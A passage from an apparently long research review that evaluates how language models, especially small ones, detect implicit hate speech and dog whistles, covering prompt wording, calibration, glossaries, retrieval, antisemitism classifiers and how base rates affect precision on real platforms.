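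Zhang and colleagues attribute the over-flagging to harmless posts that mention sensitive groups and topics, such as a news headline about vandals who targeted a Black woman's home. ToxiGen's harmless statements rarely mention both, and Llama 2 reached an F1 of about 0.9 on that dataset with every prompt wording. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets differ in other ways. For example, the harmless tweets in Latent Hatred come from hate groups' accounts, so they may share vocabulary with the hateful ones. A stricter test would change only the group's name, as Jin and colleagues did with the HateCheck templates.

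### Confidence that doesn't identify mistakes

A developer could use the model to classify clear cases and send uncertain ones to moderators, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the confidence percentage the model generated, the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer, and the probability of the answer token.

They then calculated an AUC for each confidence measure, which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. On Latent Hatred, the AUC ranged across models from 0.50 to 0.58 for the stated percentage, 0.53 to 0.59 for agreement between runs, and 0.64 to 0.67 for token probability. Token probability did much better on ToxiGen, with 0.89 to 0.96, but the models made few mistakes there.

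The researchers also measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers. The usual measure sorts answers into bands by confidence:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between the band's average confidence and its accuracy)

Llama 2 was right on roughly two thirds of the Latent Hatred posts, but most of its token probabilities were above 0.9. Its stated confidence was mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, which was closer to its accuracy and so gave a lower calibration error. The model may have copied this range from the examples in the prompt, which carried confidences of 60%, 70% and 90%. Its stated confidence stayed in much the same range on ToxiGen, where about 92% of its answers were right.

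A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful for sorting posts. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives 75% as its confidence has no calibration error, but a moderator can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. The problem shows up in the AUC, which would be 0.5.

### What two examples can change

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, ran a smaller comparison that seems to point the other way. They gave four models 1,000 posts each from Latent Hatred and SBIC, half of them hateful, first with no examples in the prompt and then with one hateful and one harmless example. The table shows the F1 scores for both tests.

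| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 → 72.2 | 26.7 → 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 → 73.2 | 37.6 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.9 → 77.0 | 57.8 → 73.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 → 75.3 | 74.0 → 76.1 |

Two examples can't cover the stereotypes behind hundreds of insinuations, so Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B must already have encoded most of the knowledge they needed. Something other than missing knowledge must have lowered their zero-shot scores.

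Kim and colleagues don't say which kind of F1 is in the table. If it is the F1 of the hateful class, a score of 15.8 means that Claude 3 Haiku caught about 9% of the hateful posts. If it is macro F1, the score is lower than the 33.3 that always giving the same answer would earn on this data. In that case, many responses probably had no readable label. The examples may have fixed the answer format, reduced refusals or shown the model how subtle a hateful post can be. Without a count of refusals, the results can't show which.

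A very low zero-shot score may therefore reflect only how the model responds to one prompt, so it is weak evidence that the model can't recognise implicit hate. The scores after two examples are also weaker than they look. If they are hateful-class F1 scores, 73 is only six points higher than a model would get by flagging every post.

### Newer small models can err either way

The Qwen models tested in 2025 do not consistently over-flag. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, ran Qwen2.5 7B on Latent Hatred with the same five types of prompt as the 2024 study. The last two columns below are calculated from their accuracy and hateful-class F1 scores.

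| Wording | Accuracy | F1 | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 69.0% | 43.9 | 31% | 7% |
| With the target | 69.5% | 50.4 | 40% | 12% |
| A or B | 69.4% | 52.0 | 43% | 14% |
| With reasoning | 62.2% | 42.4 | 36% | 21% |
| Fill in the blank | 64.9% | 65.7 | 87% | 49% |

With the plain yes-or-no question, this model missed two thirds of the hateful posts but rarely flagged harmless ones. With the fill-in-the-blank wording, it caught most of the hateful posts but also flagged half of the harmless ones. A developer who had tried only one of these prompts would have misjudged which errors the model tends to make.

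Im gave the slightly older Qwen2 7B the harder task of labeling 4,126 Latent Hatred posts as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. The table counts a post as flagged if it received either hate label. The shares are calculated from the precision and recall in the thesis. The last row shows results for a BERT model that Im fine-tuned on the same dataset.

| Prompt | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | F1 for implicit hate |
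|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 96% | 73% | 17.0 |
| With definitions of explicit and implicit hate | 98% | 76% | 23.0 |
| With the implicit types to consider | 99% | 85% | 34.8 |
| With the types as separate labels | 100% | 98% | 38.4 |
| One example per label | 91% | 58% | 20.7 |
| Eight examples per label | 73% | 34% | 31.2 |
| Eight examples and the types to consider | 79% | 39% | 41.2 |
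| Fine-tuned BERT | 69% | 11% | 66.2 |

Naming the types of implicit hate in the prompt made Qwen2 flag more posts, both hateful and harmless. When the types were separate labels, it flagged 98% of the harmless posts, although its F1 for implicit hate rose. Giving it eight examples per label widened the gap between the rates at which it flagged implicit hate and harmless posts from 23 to 39 percentage points. Adding the types to the examples left that gap almost unchanged.

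Even with the best prompt, Qwen2 labelled 412 of the 1,250 implicit posts as explicit hate and 300 as not hateful. The 412 errors don't affect a detector that only answers yes or no, since both kinds of post count as hate. Im found that these posts often contain words such as "kill", "jihad" or "Hitler". The model gave the explicit label to 57% of the posts in the threats type, and some of those posts make open demands. The dataset labels "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as implicit hate, but the post would meet the exclusion part of the example prompt's threat criterion without any inference.

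The model's more serious error was calling 300 posts harmless. It missed 37% of the inferiority posts, 36% of the ironic ones and 34% of the threats, but only 14% to 21% of the posts in the three other main types. Irony and casual condescension are plausibly harder for the model to detect. But ElSherief and colleagues also added extra posts to only these three types, so the difference may partly reflect where the posts came from.

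*Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection* (Gerritsen, 2025), a second Amsterdam thesis, found little benefit from more detailed instructions. It tested Qwen2.5 7B on tweets labelled as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive (abuse is a broader category than hate speech). A plain prompt had an F1 of 0.19 on implicit abuse. Adding definitions gave 0.18, asking for a short explanation that considered the target gave 0.25, and naming the six Latent Hatred types gave 0.26. These gains are no larger than the effect of changing the temperature, which controls randomness. The explanation prompt's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 across temperature settings. A fine-tuned BERT reached only 0.29, so implicit abuse was hard for a trained model too.

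Asking for reasoning has had mixed results. In the 2024 study, the prompt with an explanation asked for the label first, so the explanation couldn't influence it. In Patel and colleagues' work on antisemitism, putting the reasoning before the label helped. None of these tests of implicit hate used a small model trained to reason at length before answering, so they don't show how well such models do. *SPAR-Hate* (2026), a system that combines the judgments of several model-played roles, is based on the premise that implicit and context-dependent hate is still hard to detect.

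### Remedies

For each post, Kim and Lee chose eight labelled examples from the training set of Latent Hatred. One method picks the examples that share the most words with the post, giving rare words more weight. Another first has the model identify the group the post targets, then prefers examples about the same group. The full system starts with the second method and switches to the first when the examples share few words with the post and the model's explanation relies only on short quoted phrases.

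| Examples in the prompt | Macro F1 | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 76.0% | 34.0% |
| Eight random | 70.5 | 75.7% | 32.1% |
| Eight with the most shared words | 73.8 | 74.7% | 25.6% |
| Eight with the same target preferred | 73.4 | 73.4% | 25.3% |
| Full system | 76.8 | 77.7% | 22.6% |

The full system caught slightly more hate and raised a third fewer false alarms than the prompt without examples. But it needs up to three model calls per post, and choosing examples that share words with the post provides more than half of the gain on its own.

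The examples also come from the same accounts and annotators as the test posts, an advantage few platforms will have. The system still missed "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which the dataset labels as hate, because the model treated it as a personal opinion.

*Implicit Hate Target Span Detection in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings* (Boudraa, Favre and Urena, 2025) tests whether models with fewer than a billion parameters can mark the words in a post that refer to the target of implicit hate. Without task-specific training, RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, scored an F1 of 72.5 on Latent Hatred and 75.8 on SBIC, outperforming the larger Llama 3.2 1B. A model with 135 million parameters, fine-tuned on only a few examples, scored 64.0 and 68.2 on the same datasets, within two points of the same model trained on all the data.

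These scores measure how well a model finds words, so they aren't comparable with the detection scores above. Such a model could supply the target that a later prompt needs with little compute, but it can't mark a group that the post never names. It also made mistakes on euphemisms and on neutral references to identity or politics, which also cause errors in full detectors.

**Comparing a post with class averages.** Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, use a model's embeddings instead of its written answer:

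1. The program runs labelled posts through the model and records each post's embedding from the last layer.
2. It averages the embeddings of the hateful posts and, separately, those of the harmless posts.
3. It assigns a new post to the class whose average is more similar to the post's own embedding.

The researchers tried this on two small moderation models. For Llama Guard 3 1B, macro F1 rose from 52.7 to 62.3 on Latent Hatred and from 52.1 to 70.3 on SBIC. For BLOOMZ-Guardrail, which has 3 billion parameters, it rose from 49.5 to 60.9 on Latent Hatred and from 44.2 to 54.5 on SBIC. In related tests on fine-tuned models, 50 examples per class worked almost as well as 500.

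Part of the gain comes from weak baselines. Proskurina and colleagues counted every "unsafe" answer from Llama Guard as a hate label, although the model also flags many other harms. BLOOMZ-Guardrail's accuracy on Latent Hatred fell from 65.6% to 63.4%. Always answering "not hateful" would have been right about 65% of the time, so the original model probably missed most of the hate, and the averages made it flag more. The researchers didn't test whether a new cutoff for the original scores would have done as well.

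Their analysis by type also suggests a limit. When they fine-tuned models on other datasets and then used averages from Latent Hatred, accuracy on the incitement posts was only 40% to 58%. One typical miss was "White Alabama is counting on you," which expresses support for one group without mentioning the other.

Fine-tuning remains the strongest option on data similar to what the model was trained on. The best RoBERTa model that Kim, Jin and colleagues trained on Latent Hatred had a macro F1 of 80.6 on that dataset, but 64.0 on SBIC and 49.5 on Learning from the Worst, the last of which is about as good as guessing.

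### Separating wording from inference

Qwen2.5 7B caught 31% of the hateful posts with one question and 87% with another because the prompt was worded differently. The wording probably also explains most of the jump after two examples were added to the prompt. It also explains misses where the criteria leave out something the dataset labels as hate, such as praise for Hitler. A developer can fix these problems by changing the question, setting a new cutoff or adding a criterion.

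Failure to infer the implied meaning better explains the errors that remain after such changes, like GPT-3.5's steady gap of about 45 points. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) divide these harder posts by whether the model lacks knowledge or context. "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" requires knowledge because it alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" requires context because the same sentence could be sincere praise. Their system sends the first kind to a model that explains the references and the second to one that tries to infer the missing situation. They warn that adding background facts to the second kind can make the sarcasm harder to detect.

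A developer can check which explanation applies to a particular miss by using Latent Hatred, which pairs each implicit post with a short annotator-written statement of what the post implies. If the model flags the statement but not the original post, the criteria work and the model missed the implication. If it flags neither, the criteria need rewriting. The test can't detect over-flagging, so the developer also needs harmless posts that mention the same groups.

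## Dog whistles

A model can apply every criterion in a prompt correctly and still mislabel a dog whistle, because the hostility lies in the term's second meaning, which the prompt doesn't contain and careful reading alone doesn't reveal. With implicit hate, a careful reader can usually work out the insinuation from the sentence and a widely known stereotype.

### How correct rules give the wrong label

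Mendelsohn and colleagues take their main example from a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley criticised a "cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". As a dog whistle, "cosmopolitan" means "Jewish". The table applies the example prompt's criteria to a shortened version of that call, "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", and to an invented travel post, "Rotterdam is the most cosmopolitan city I know."

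| Criterion | Travel post | Call to end the experiment, ordinary meaning | The same call, coded meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Not met: a city | Not met: worldly people are not a protected group | Met: Jewish people |
| Insult | Not met | Not met | Not met: no slur or general claim |
| Threat | Not met | Not met | Arguably met: a call to end Jewish influence or presence |
| Context | No hostility to judge | Met: the writer means it | Met: the writer means it |
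| Label | No | No | Yes |

A model that knows only the ordinary meaning of "cosmopolitan" follows every rule and still labels the call harmless. Banning the word would correct that label but make the label for the travel post wrong. It would also flag people ordering the cocktail called a cosmopolitan, which is the ordinary use given in *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024).

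Researchers interpret the word's coded meaning differently. Sasse and colleagues describe it as an attack on a multicultural and intellectual society, not on Jewish people specifically. Under that reading, the text again fails the target criterion, so the label goes back to No. A detector therefore has to recognize that a term has a coded meaning, identify that meaning, and determine whether the writer intends it.

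### What GPT-3 knew about coded terms

Mendelsohn and colleagues published the first large-scale computational study of dog whistles. They compiled a glossary of 340 English terms, mostly from US politics, with over 1,000 spellings and variants. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the kind of speaker who uses the term, a source and a real example. Most of the terms are racist, transphobic, antisemitic or white supremacist, but a few only signal things such as religious identity.

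They first tested whether GPT-3, a model far above the 10-billion-parameter limit, could explain the terms. They tried 12 prompts on 480 variants of the terms, and one researcher checked all 5,760 answers. When the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted that the meaning was secret, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers. Adding only the hint raised this to 29.6%, adding only the definition raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. Much of the knowledge was already in the model, but whether it appeared in the answers depended on the prompt.

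In another test, GPT-3 had to produce its own examples of dog whistles. Across many prompts it named 153 of the 340 terms (45%), including 69.4% of the terms typical of formal politics but only 12.9% of those from informal online speech. The table shows the results of both tests for five types of term. The last column covers formal terms only.

| Type of term | Terms in the glossary | Answers with the correct hidden meaning | Formal terms that GPT-3 named |
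|---|---|---|---|
| Islamophobic | 16 | 65.4% | 100% |
| Racist | 76 | 53.2% | 80.3% |
| Antisemitic | 73 | 46.2% | 71.7% |
| White supremacist | 48 | 44.8% | 83.3% |
| Transphobic | 73 | 22.9% | 44.8% |

Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that transphobic terms are newer, rarer in the training data, and often emoji in profiles rather than words in posts. They also suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose dog whistles. If so, a model can best identify a dog whistle after outsiders have written about it, when it has already become less useful as a code. Both tests covered only terms with a hidden meaning, so they don't show how often GPT-3 would wrongly assign a hidden meaning to an innocent word.

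The third experiment tested Perspective, Google Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. The researchers filled 237 hateful HateCheck templates with the usual name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle, which gave 7,665 sentences. Sentences with dog whistles got lower toxicity scores on average than those that named the group openly, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

The rest of each sentence stayed openly hostile, so the experiment isolates the target criterion. The score fell because Perspective no longer recognised who was under attack. Slurs also scored lower than ordinary group names on average, which fits this explanation. Real dog whistles often appear in polite sentences, which give a detector even less evidence of hate. Perspective is a trained classifier, though, and a prompted model may not show the same drop.

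### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested four models on dog whistles in context: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral. None of them is small, though OpenAI and Google don't disclose the sizes of theirs. Mixtral is several times over the limit for a small model.

The first test had 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle, a quarter used a glossary term innocently, and a quarter contained no glossary term. The researchers recruited 62 crowdworkers as a human baseline. The table shows accuracy with and without examples in the prompt.

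| | Is there a dog whistle? | Which words are it? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% → 76.0% | 58.0% → 65.7% | 52.0% → 60.6% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% → 86.6% | 59.8% → 71.1% | 54.6% → 67.0% |
| Mixtral | 68.0% → 81.0% | 59.0% → 69.0% | 58.0% → 67.0% |
| Gemini | 81.0% → 86.7% | 69.7% → 75.5% | 66.7% → 73.5% |

A program that flagged every sentence containing a glossary term would score 75% in the first column, because it would err only on the innocent uses. The crowdworkers and Mixtral without examples scored lower. The best model scored about 12 points higher than the program, on a test with a margin of error of about 7 points.

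The second test gave the model more help. The prompt contained one term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences using the term, and the model had to pick out the coded uses. Kruk and colleagues repeated each prompt up to five times and kept only the labels that never changed. GPT-4 reached 96.2% precision on coded uses but missed more of them. Gemini's results got much worse with repetition because its answers varied, and both Gemini and Mixtral refused some items.

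The researchers then applied this method to about 100,000 real passages, drawn from over 7 million they had collected that contained a glossary term. The passages came from the US Congress and 45 controversial Reddit communities. GPT-4 labelled each of the 100,000 three times, and the 16,550 it consistently labelled as coded became the Silent Signals dataset, which covers 298 terms.

Precision was 85.3% in a manual check of 400 of these examples. Some of the errors were coded uses whose meaning differed from the glossary's. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a term aimed at Muslims, but some Reddit users aimed it at liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%.

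Most of the remaining errors were on what Kruk and colleagues call referential speech. In one example from 2001, a member of Congress warned that the US campaign against terrorism could become a war on Islam, referring to the coded association between the two to criticise it. Small models also mistake criticism for hate speech when they classify counter-speech, and knowing the coded meaning doesn't prevent this.

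Precision also depends on how common coded uses are. Of the 16,550 examples, about 14,100 are correct and 2,400 are not. If the other passages were all ordinary uses, GPT-4 mislabelled about 2.8% of ordinary uses. If coded uses were ten times rarer on a platform, the same error rates would give about 1,400 correct flags and 2,800 false alarms per 100,000 matches, a precision of about one third.

Silent Signals has two drawbacks as a test set for a small model. It contains only coded uses, so a detector that flags everything would score perfectly. To measure false alarms, a developer has to label some ordinary uses of the same terms. The labels also come from GPT-4, so the dataset leaves out coded uses that GPT-4 missed.

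### Finding terms that no list contains

All of these tests start from known terms, but Sasse and colleagues built a benchmark, FETCH!, for finding unknown ones. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the glossary terms that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The three collections are the Silent Signals posts from Reddit, about 300,000 posts from Gab (a platform popular with the far right), and 7 million tweets.

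The score is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because people have to check every candidate:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

An older method, Word2Vec, represents each word by the words that usually surround it and looks for close neighbours of the known terms. Its best scores were 5.9 out of 100 on Reddit, 2.5 on Twitter and 1.9 on Gab. On Reddit, its precision was 5.5% and its recall was 8.4%, so a reviewer would have to reject about 17 candidates for each real dog whistle and would still miss over 90% of the dog whistles.

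The researchers' own system, EarShot, uses language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters:

1. It turns every post into an embedding.
2. For each post that contains a known term, it finds the most similar other post.
3. It then asks a language model to list any dog whistles in the similar posts. In a cheaper version, a classifier or language model discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program extracts terms from the rest.

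EarShot scored 2 to 20 points higher than the older methods, but those scored so low that even the largest gain leaves the score at roughly a quarter of the maximum. When the cheaper version uses a hate speech classifier as the filter, the classifier may discard posts containing dog whistles it doesn't recognize.

The benchmark may understate or overstate EarShot's performance. It counts a new dog whistle as an error if the glossary doesn't list it. But the glossary has been online since 2023, so the training data of a later model may include the hidden terms.

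*IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the wider vocabulary of two extremist forums, Stormfront and Incels. Some of this vocabulary is hateful, and some only shows that the writer belongs to the group. Specialists labelled 3,050 candidate words per forum, and seven models then classified the words as in-group language or not. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 of 64.4 on Stormfront and 80.0 on Incels.

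Stormfront may not have been the harder forum for the model. Only 399 of its candidate words were in-group language, compared with 1,401 for Incels, so calling every word in-group would score 23 on Stormfront and 63 on Incels. Many Incels terms also share a few recognisable word parts, and without those terms the best Incels score fell to 71.0.

Instructions that named the forum and its ideology and gave examples raised the best F1 by about 10 points on both forums compared with a bare definition. Adding posts that used the word made most models label more words as in-group, which raised recall and lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suggest that signs that a post came from an extremist forum were enough to push the models towards answering Yes.

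Sample posts were much more useful for explaining a word. When Llama 3.3 defined Incels terms, 44.7% of its definitions were correct with no posts and 90.3% with ten. For Stormfront terms, 73.5% were correct with ten posts. Some Stormfront codes are acronyms, and sample posts don't show what the letters stand for.

### Antisemitic posts and reports

Two later studies tested models on antisemitism, which often takes the form of coded references. Of Patel and colleagues' tweets, 17% are antisemitic under the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), though critics dispute some of the definition's examples about Israel. The F1 scores below are for the antisemitic class, on which a model that flagged every tweet would score 0.29.

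Adding the short IHRA definition to the prompt left most models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Also adding its list of examples helped most models, but lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. When Patel and colleagues asked each model to define antisemitism, these two were among the three that didn't mention the IHRA definition. One explanation is that a written policy mainly prompts a model to use what it learned in training.

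The guided steps described earlier, which ask about sarcasm, quotation and coded language, were more reliable. With a majority vote over 30 runs, they raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with a plain request to think step by step, and Llama 8B gained the most. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 0.66, while the 24-billion-parameter Mistral matched a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 0.58. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral scored 0.49 with the guided steps, but that was a single run on slightly fewer tweets.

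On an earlier version of the dataset, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with guided steps scored 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect antisemitism. However, about a third of the tweets that Llama flagged were harmless.

Patel and colleagues also read 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. They attributed 28% of the errors to tone, offensive language or stereotypes, 25% to quotations and news reports, and 21% to opinions. All eight models flagged a tweet that mocked a conspiracy theory about the financier George Soros, as well as a misspelling of "likes" and a baseball player's nickname that both resemble a slur. The models reacted to the form of a word and missed how the writer used it. None of the categories covers coded language, so the study doesn't show how many dog whistles the models missed.

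Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B on reports of events rather than on hateful posts. Two sets of reports came from organisations that track antisemitism, the AMCHA Initiative and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL). A third set described harmless events, such as a Passover meal or a Jewish folk dance class. The table shows the share of reports each model labelled antisemitic, with and without definitions in the prompt.

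| Reports | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Campus incidents (AMCHA) | 93.58% → 93.76% | 99.71% → 99.91% |
| Incidents across the US (ADL) | 97.63% → 90.78% | 98.39% → 98.45% |
| Harmless Jewish events | 0% → 0% | 1.56% → 13.36% |

The definitions hardly changed how many real incidents the small model caught, but they made its false alarms more than eight times as common. GPT-4o had no false alarms, but it also wrote the harmless reports, which favours it in this comparison.

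Definitions helped GPT-4o with the kinds of incident that require historical knowledge to recognise. Its F1 for recognising classical antisemitic tropes rose from 61.8% to 74.7%. One report described a chalked slogan saying that a rapper known for antisemitic remarks had been right. The slogan mentions no trope, and GPT-4o applied the trope label only when the prompt included definitions.

Performance fell sharply on ordinary news. Of 224 labelled articles from campus newspapers, 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o, when given definitions, found 10 of them and raised 27 false alarms.

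### What small models have been tested on

The table gives the results for models under 10 billion parameters. It also includes *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a benchmark of coded complaints in Chinese customer reviews, which are unrelated to hate but pose a similar problem.

| Study | Small models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasse and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Finding new dog whistles, as part of EarShot | System gained 2 to 20 points over older methods |
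| de Kock and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Recognising extremist in-group words | Tended to do worse than larger versions |
| Patel and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 8B | Antisemitic tweets, coded or not | Guided steps helped, Llama most |
| Halevy and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Reports of antisemitic incidents | Definitions raised false alarms |
| *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Coded language in Chinese reviews | Qwen had the highest precision, but no model was best on every measure |

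There seems to be no published test of whether a model this small can tell coded uses of an English dog whistle from ordinary ones when the prompt gives the meaning. A small detector with a glossary would have to do this, so its developer would need to test for it. The test would need perhaps twenty terms, with coded, ordinary and critical uses of each, and a separate score for each kind of use.

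### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to supply the meanings of dog whistles in the prompt, and GPT-4's 96.2% precision shows that a large model can use them well. A program can search each post for glossary terms and add only the matching entries. Including the whole glossary is a poor alternative because, at 30 tokens per entry, 340 entries would add about 10,000 tokens to every call, and Llama 8B already did worse with an IHRA text of 767 tokens.

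The main drawback of a glossary is false alarms on innocent uses. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that many of the terms are more common in their ordinary sense. Words for banks and bankers can be antisemitic code, for instance, but usually refer to banks. Kruk and colleagues left four terms out of their Congress sample because an initial check found no coded uses. A glossary entry may also lead a small model to treat every use as coded, much as the definitions did in Halevy and colleagues' test.

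A detector can wrongly flag the people it should protect. Some listed dog whistles come from the targeted group's own speech, such as a Yiddish word that antisemites have adopted. Other people use coded language to avoid censorship or stay safe, and a detector that decodes it could expose them.

Glossaries also go out of date. Mendelsohn and colleagues trace how the name Willie Horton, from a 1988 US campaign advertisement about a Black prisoner, stopped working as a racist dog whistle once critics called it out. The change in how "terrorist" is used is harder to notice, because the glossary entry still matches the word but gives the model the wrong meaning. Each entry therefore needs to be dated and reviewed.

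Another approach is to retrieve relevant text before labeling each post. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a Contextual AI system that retrieves passages from a written hate speech policy. When the researchers added three groups to the policy, including homeless people, the system scored an F1 of 0.972 on attacks against those groups without retraining. Llama Guard 3 8B, whose policy they left unchanged, scored 0.420 when they counted only its hate category.

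The system retrieves rules, but detecting a dog whistle requires knowing its current meaning. Willats and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't make up for gaps in its documents, that it may retrieve the wrong passage, and that each lookup adds computation. Policy edits can also have side effects. When they removed homeless people from the policy, the share of attacks on Trump voters that the system caught fell from 94% to 85%. The model that writes the answers is a version of Llama 3.3, so the results provide little evidence about small models.

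De Kock and colleagues' experiment suggests that a larger model could keep the documents current by drafting a definition of each new term from ten recent posts. Someone would have to approve each definition before the small model used it, since about a quarter of the Stormfront definitions were not fully correct. For one term that is also the name of a helicopter, all ten sample posts were about real helicopters.

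Researchers can also train on recent posts instead of looking terms up. De Kock and colleagues further trained a small classifier on millions of forum posts. It got better at detecting anti-immigrant hate after training on Stormfront and misogyny after training on Incels. But this approach gives up the main advantage of prompting, and the classifier needs retraining as the vocabulary changes.

The rest of a thread may show whether "cosmopolitan" refers to a cocktail, a city or a group of people. Patel and colleagues' annotators could see each tweet's images, links and replies, while the models saw only its text. The models' explanations for some of the antisemitic tweets they missed included requests for more context, which the researchers agreed was necessary.

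Context makes every prompt longer and requires the platform to process more of its users' writing. It can also mislead the model. De Kock and colleagues note that members of extremist forums also use their vocabulary in harmless conversations, and the models they tested became less precise when the prompt included posts from the forum. If the prompt includes a user's history, the detector may start to classify posts by who wrote them rather than by their content.

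Identifying dog whistles may take specialists rather than ordinary moderators, since Kruk and colleagues' crowdworkers chose the correct meaning from a list only 47.3% of the time. De Kock and colleagues hired doctoral researchers who study the two forums, at $37 an hour. In a pilot of 50 words per forum, these researchers agreed with one of the paper's authors at kappas of 0.76 and 0.79. At an assumed one minute per word, labelling one forum's 3,050 candidates would take about 51 hours and cost nearly $1,900.

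That is feasible once, but the vocabulary keeps changing, and the work exposes people to a great deal of hateful material. Specialists are also outsiders to the groups they study, and Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that insiders have little reason to explain a code whose value depends on secrecy. A platform can therefore use specialists' time better by having them approve new glossary entries and review disputed posts instead of reading every match.

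## Deciding whether the detector is good enough to use

Hateful posts make up between 11% and 69% of each of the three main test sets. Hate is far rarer on most platforms, so the false positive rate matters much more there.

### What rarity does to a good score

Precision depends on the share of posts that are hateful (s), the recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

precision = (s × R) / (s × R + (1 − s) × F)

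The table applies this calculation to a hypothetical platform with 10,000 posts, 1% of them hateful, using error rates from the average and best runs in Bateni's HateCheck experiments. The last column repeats the calculation with 0.29% of posts hateful, the average rate researchers measured on Twitter.

| Detector | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Flags that are right | Flags that are right at 0.29% |
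|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run (95.9% recall, 32.4% false positives) | 96 of 100 | 3,208 of 9,900 | 3% | 0.9% |
| Best run (96.4% recall, 7.9% false positives) | 96 of 100 | 782 of 9,900 | 11% | 3.4% |

These figures are only illustrative, since ordinary posts should cause fewer false alarms than HateCheck's harmless cases. Still, for at least half of its flags to be right, the better detector could flag at most about 1% of harmless posts on the invented platform, and about 0.3% at the Twitter rate.

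Rarity also misleads researchers who use a detector to count hate. The better detector flags 8.8% of the invented platform's posts, almost nine times the true share. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.088 − 0.079) / (0.964 − 0.079), or about 1%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate, though. A researcher who used 7% instead of 7.9% would get 2%, twice the true figure.

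### One day of Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested detectors on posts in the proportions found on Twitter. They sampled from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. For each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 with a preference for tweets that had already attracted likes, replies or shares, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time.

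On average across the languages, 0.29% of the random tweets were hateful, and 0.025% were violent hate. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, though the researchers couldn't tell which ones Twitter had removed and which their writers had deleted. Account suspensions explain only 8.6 of those 20.4 percentage points. With other features of the tweet and its writer held constant, hateful tweets were 2.6 points more likely to disappear than others, a difference that could be due to chance. For scams the difference was 29 points. A new detector therefore doesn't have to be very good to improve on Twitter's moderation at the time.

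The researchers then ran Google's Perspective, GPT-5.1 and the most popular open classifiers for each language on the random tweets. They scored them by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of hateful posts. Perspective was the best classifier in all eight languages, scoring 0.11 in English, 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish. About 0.2% of the English tweets were hateful, so 0.11 is far better than chance, but no threshold combined high precision with high recall.

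GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate but had very low precision, even though its prompt carefully listed criteria. The prompt covered threats, dehumanisation, support for hateful entities, derogation and subtle animosity, and excluded posts that were merely offensive or political. It did not exempt quoted hate. It also included age, disability and serious disease, which the annotators' definition did not, so some of the apparent false alarms may be due to differences of definition.

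Among the tweets that the classifiers scored highest, the most common false alarms were rude posts that attacked no protected group, which made up 38% of the top 0.5%. Most of the other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context or spelling. Small models show the same weaknesses on HateCheck, but Tonneau and colleagues didn't test a small model with a prompt. The English results also rest on only 58 hateful tweets among 30,000.

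### What human review costs

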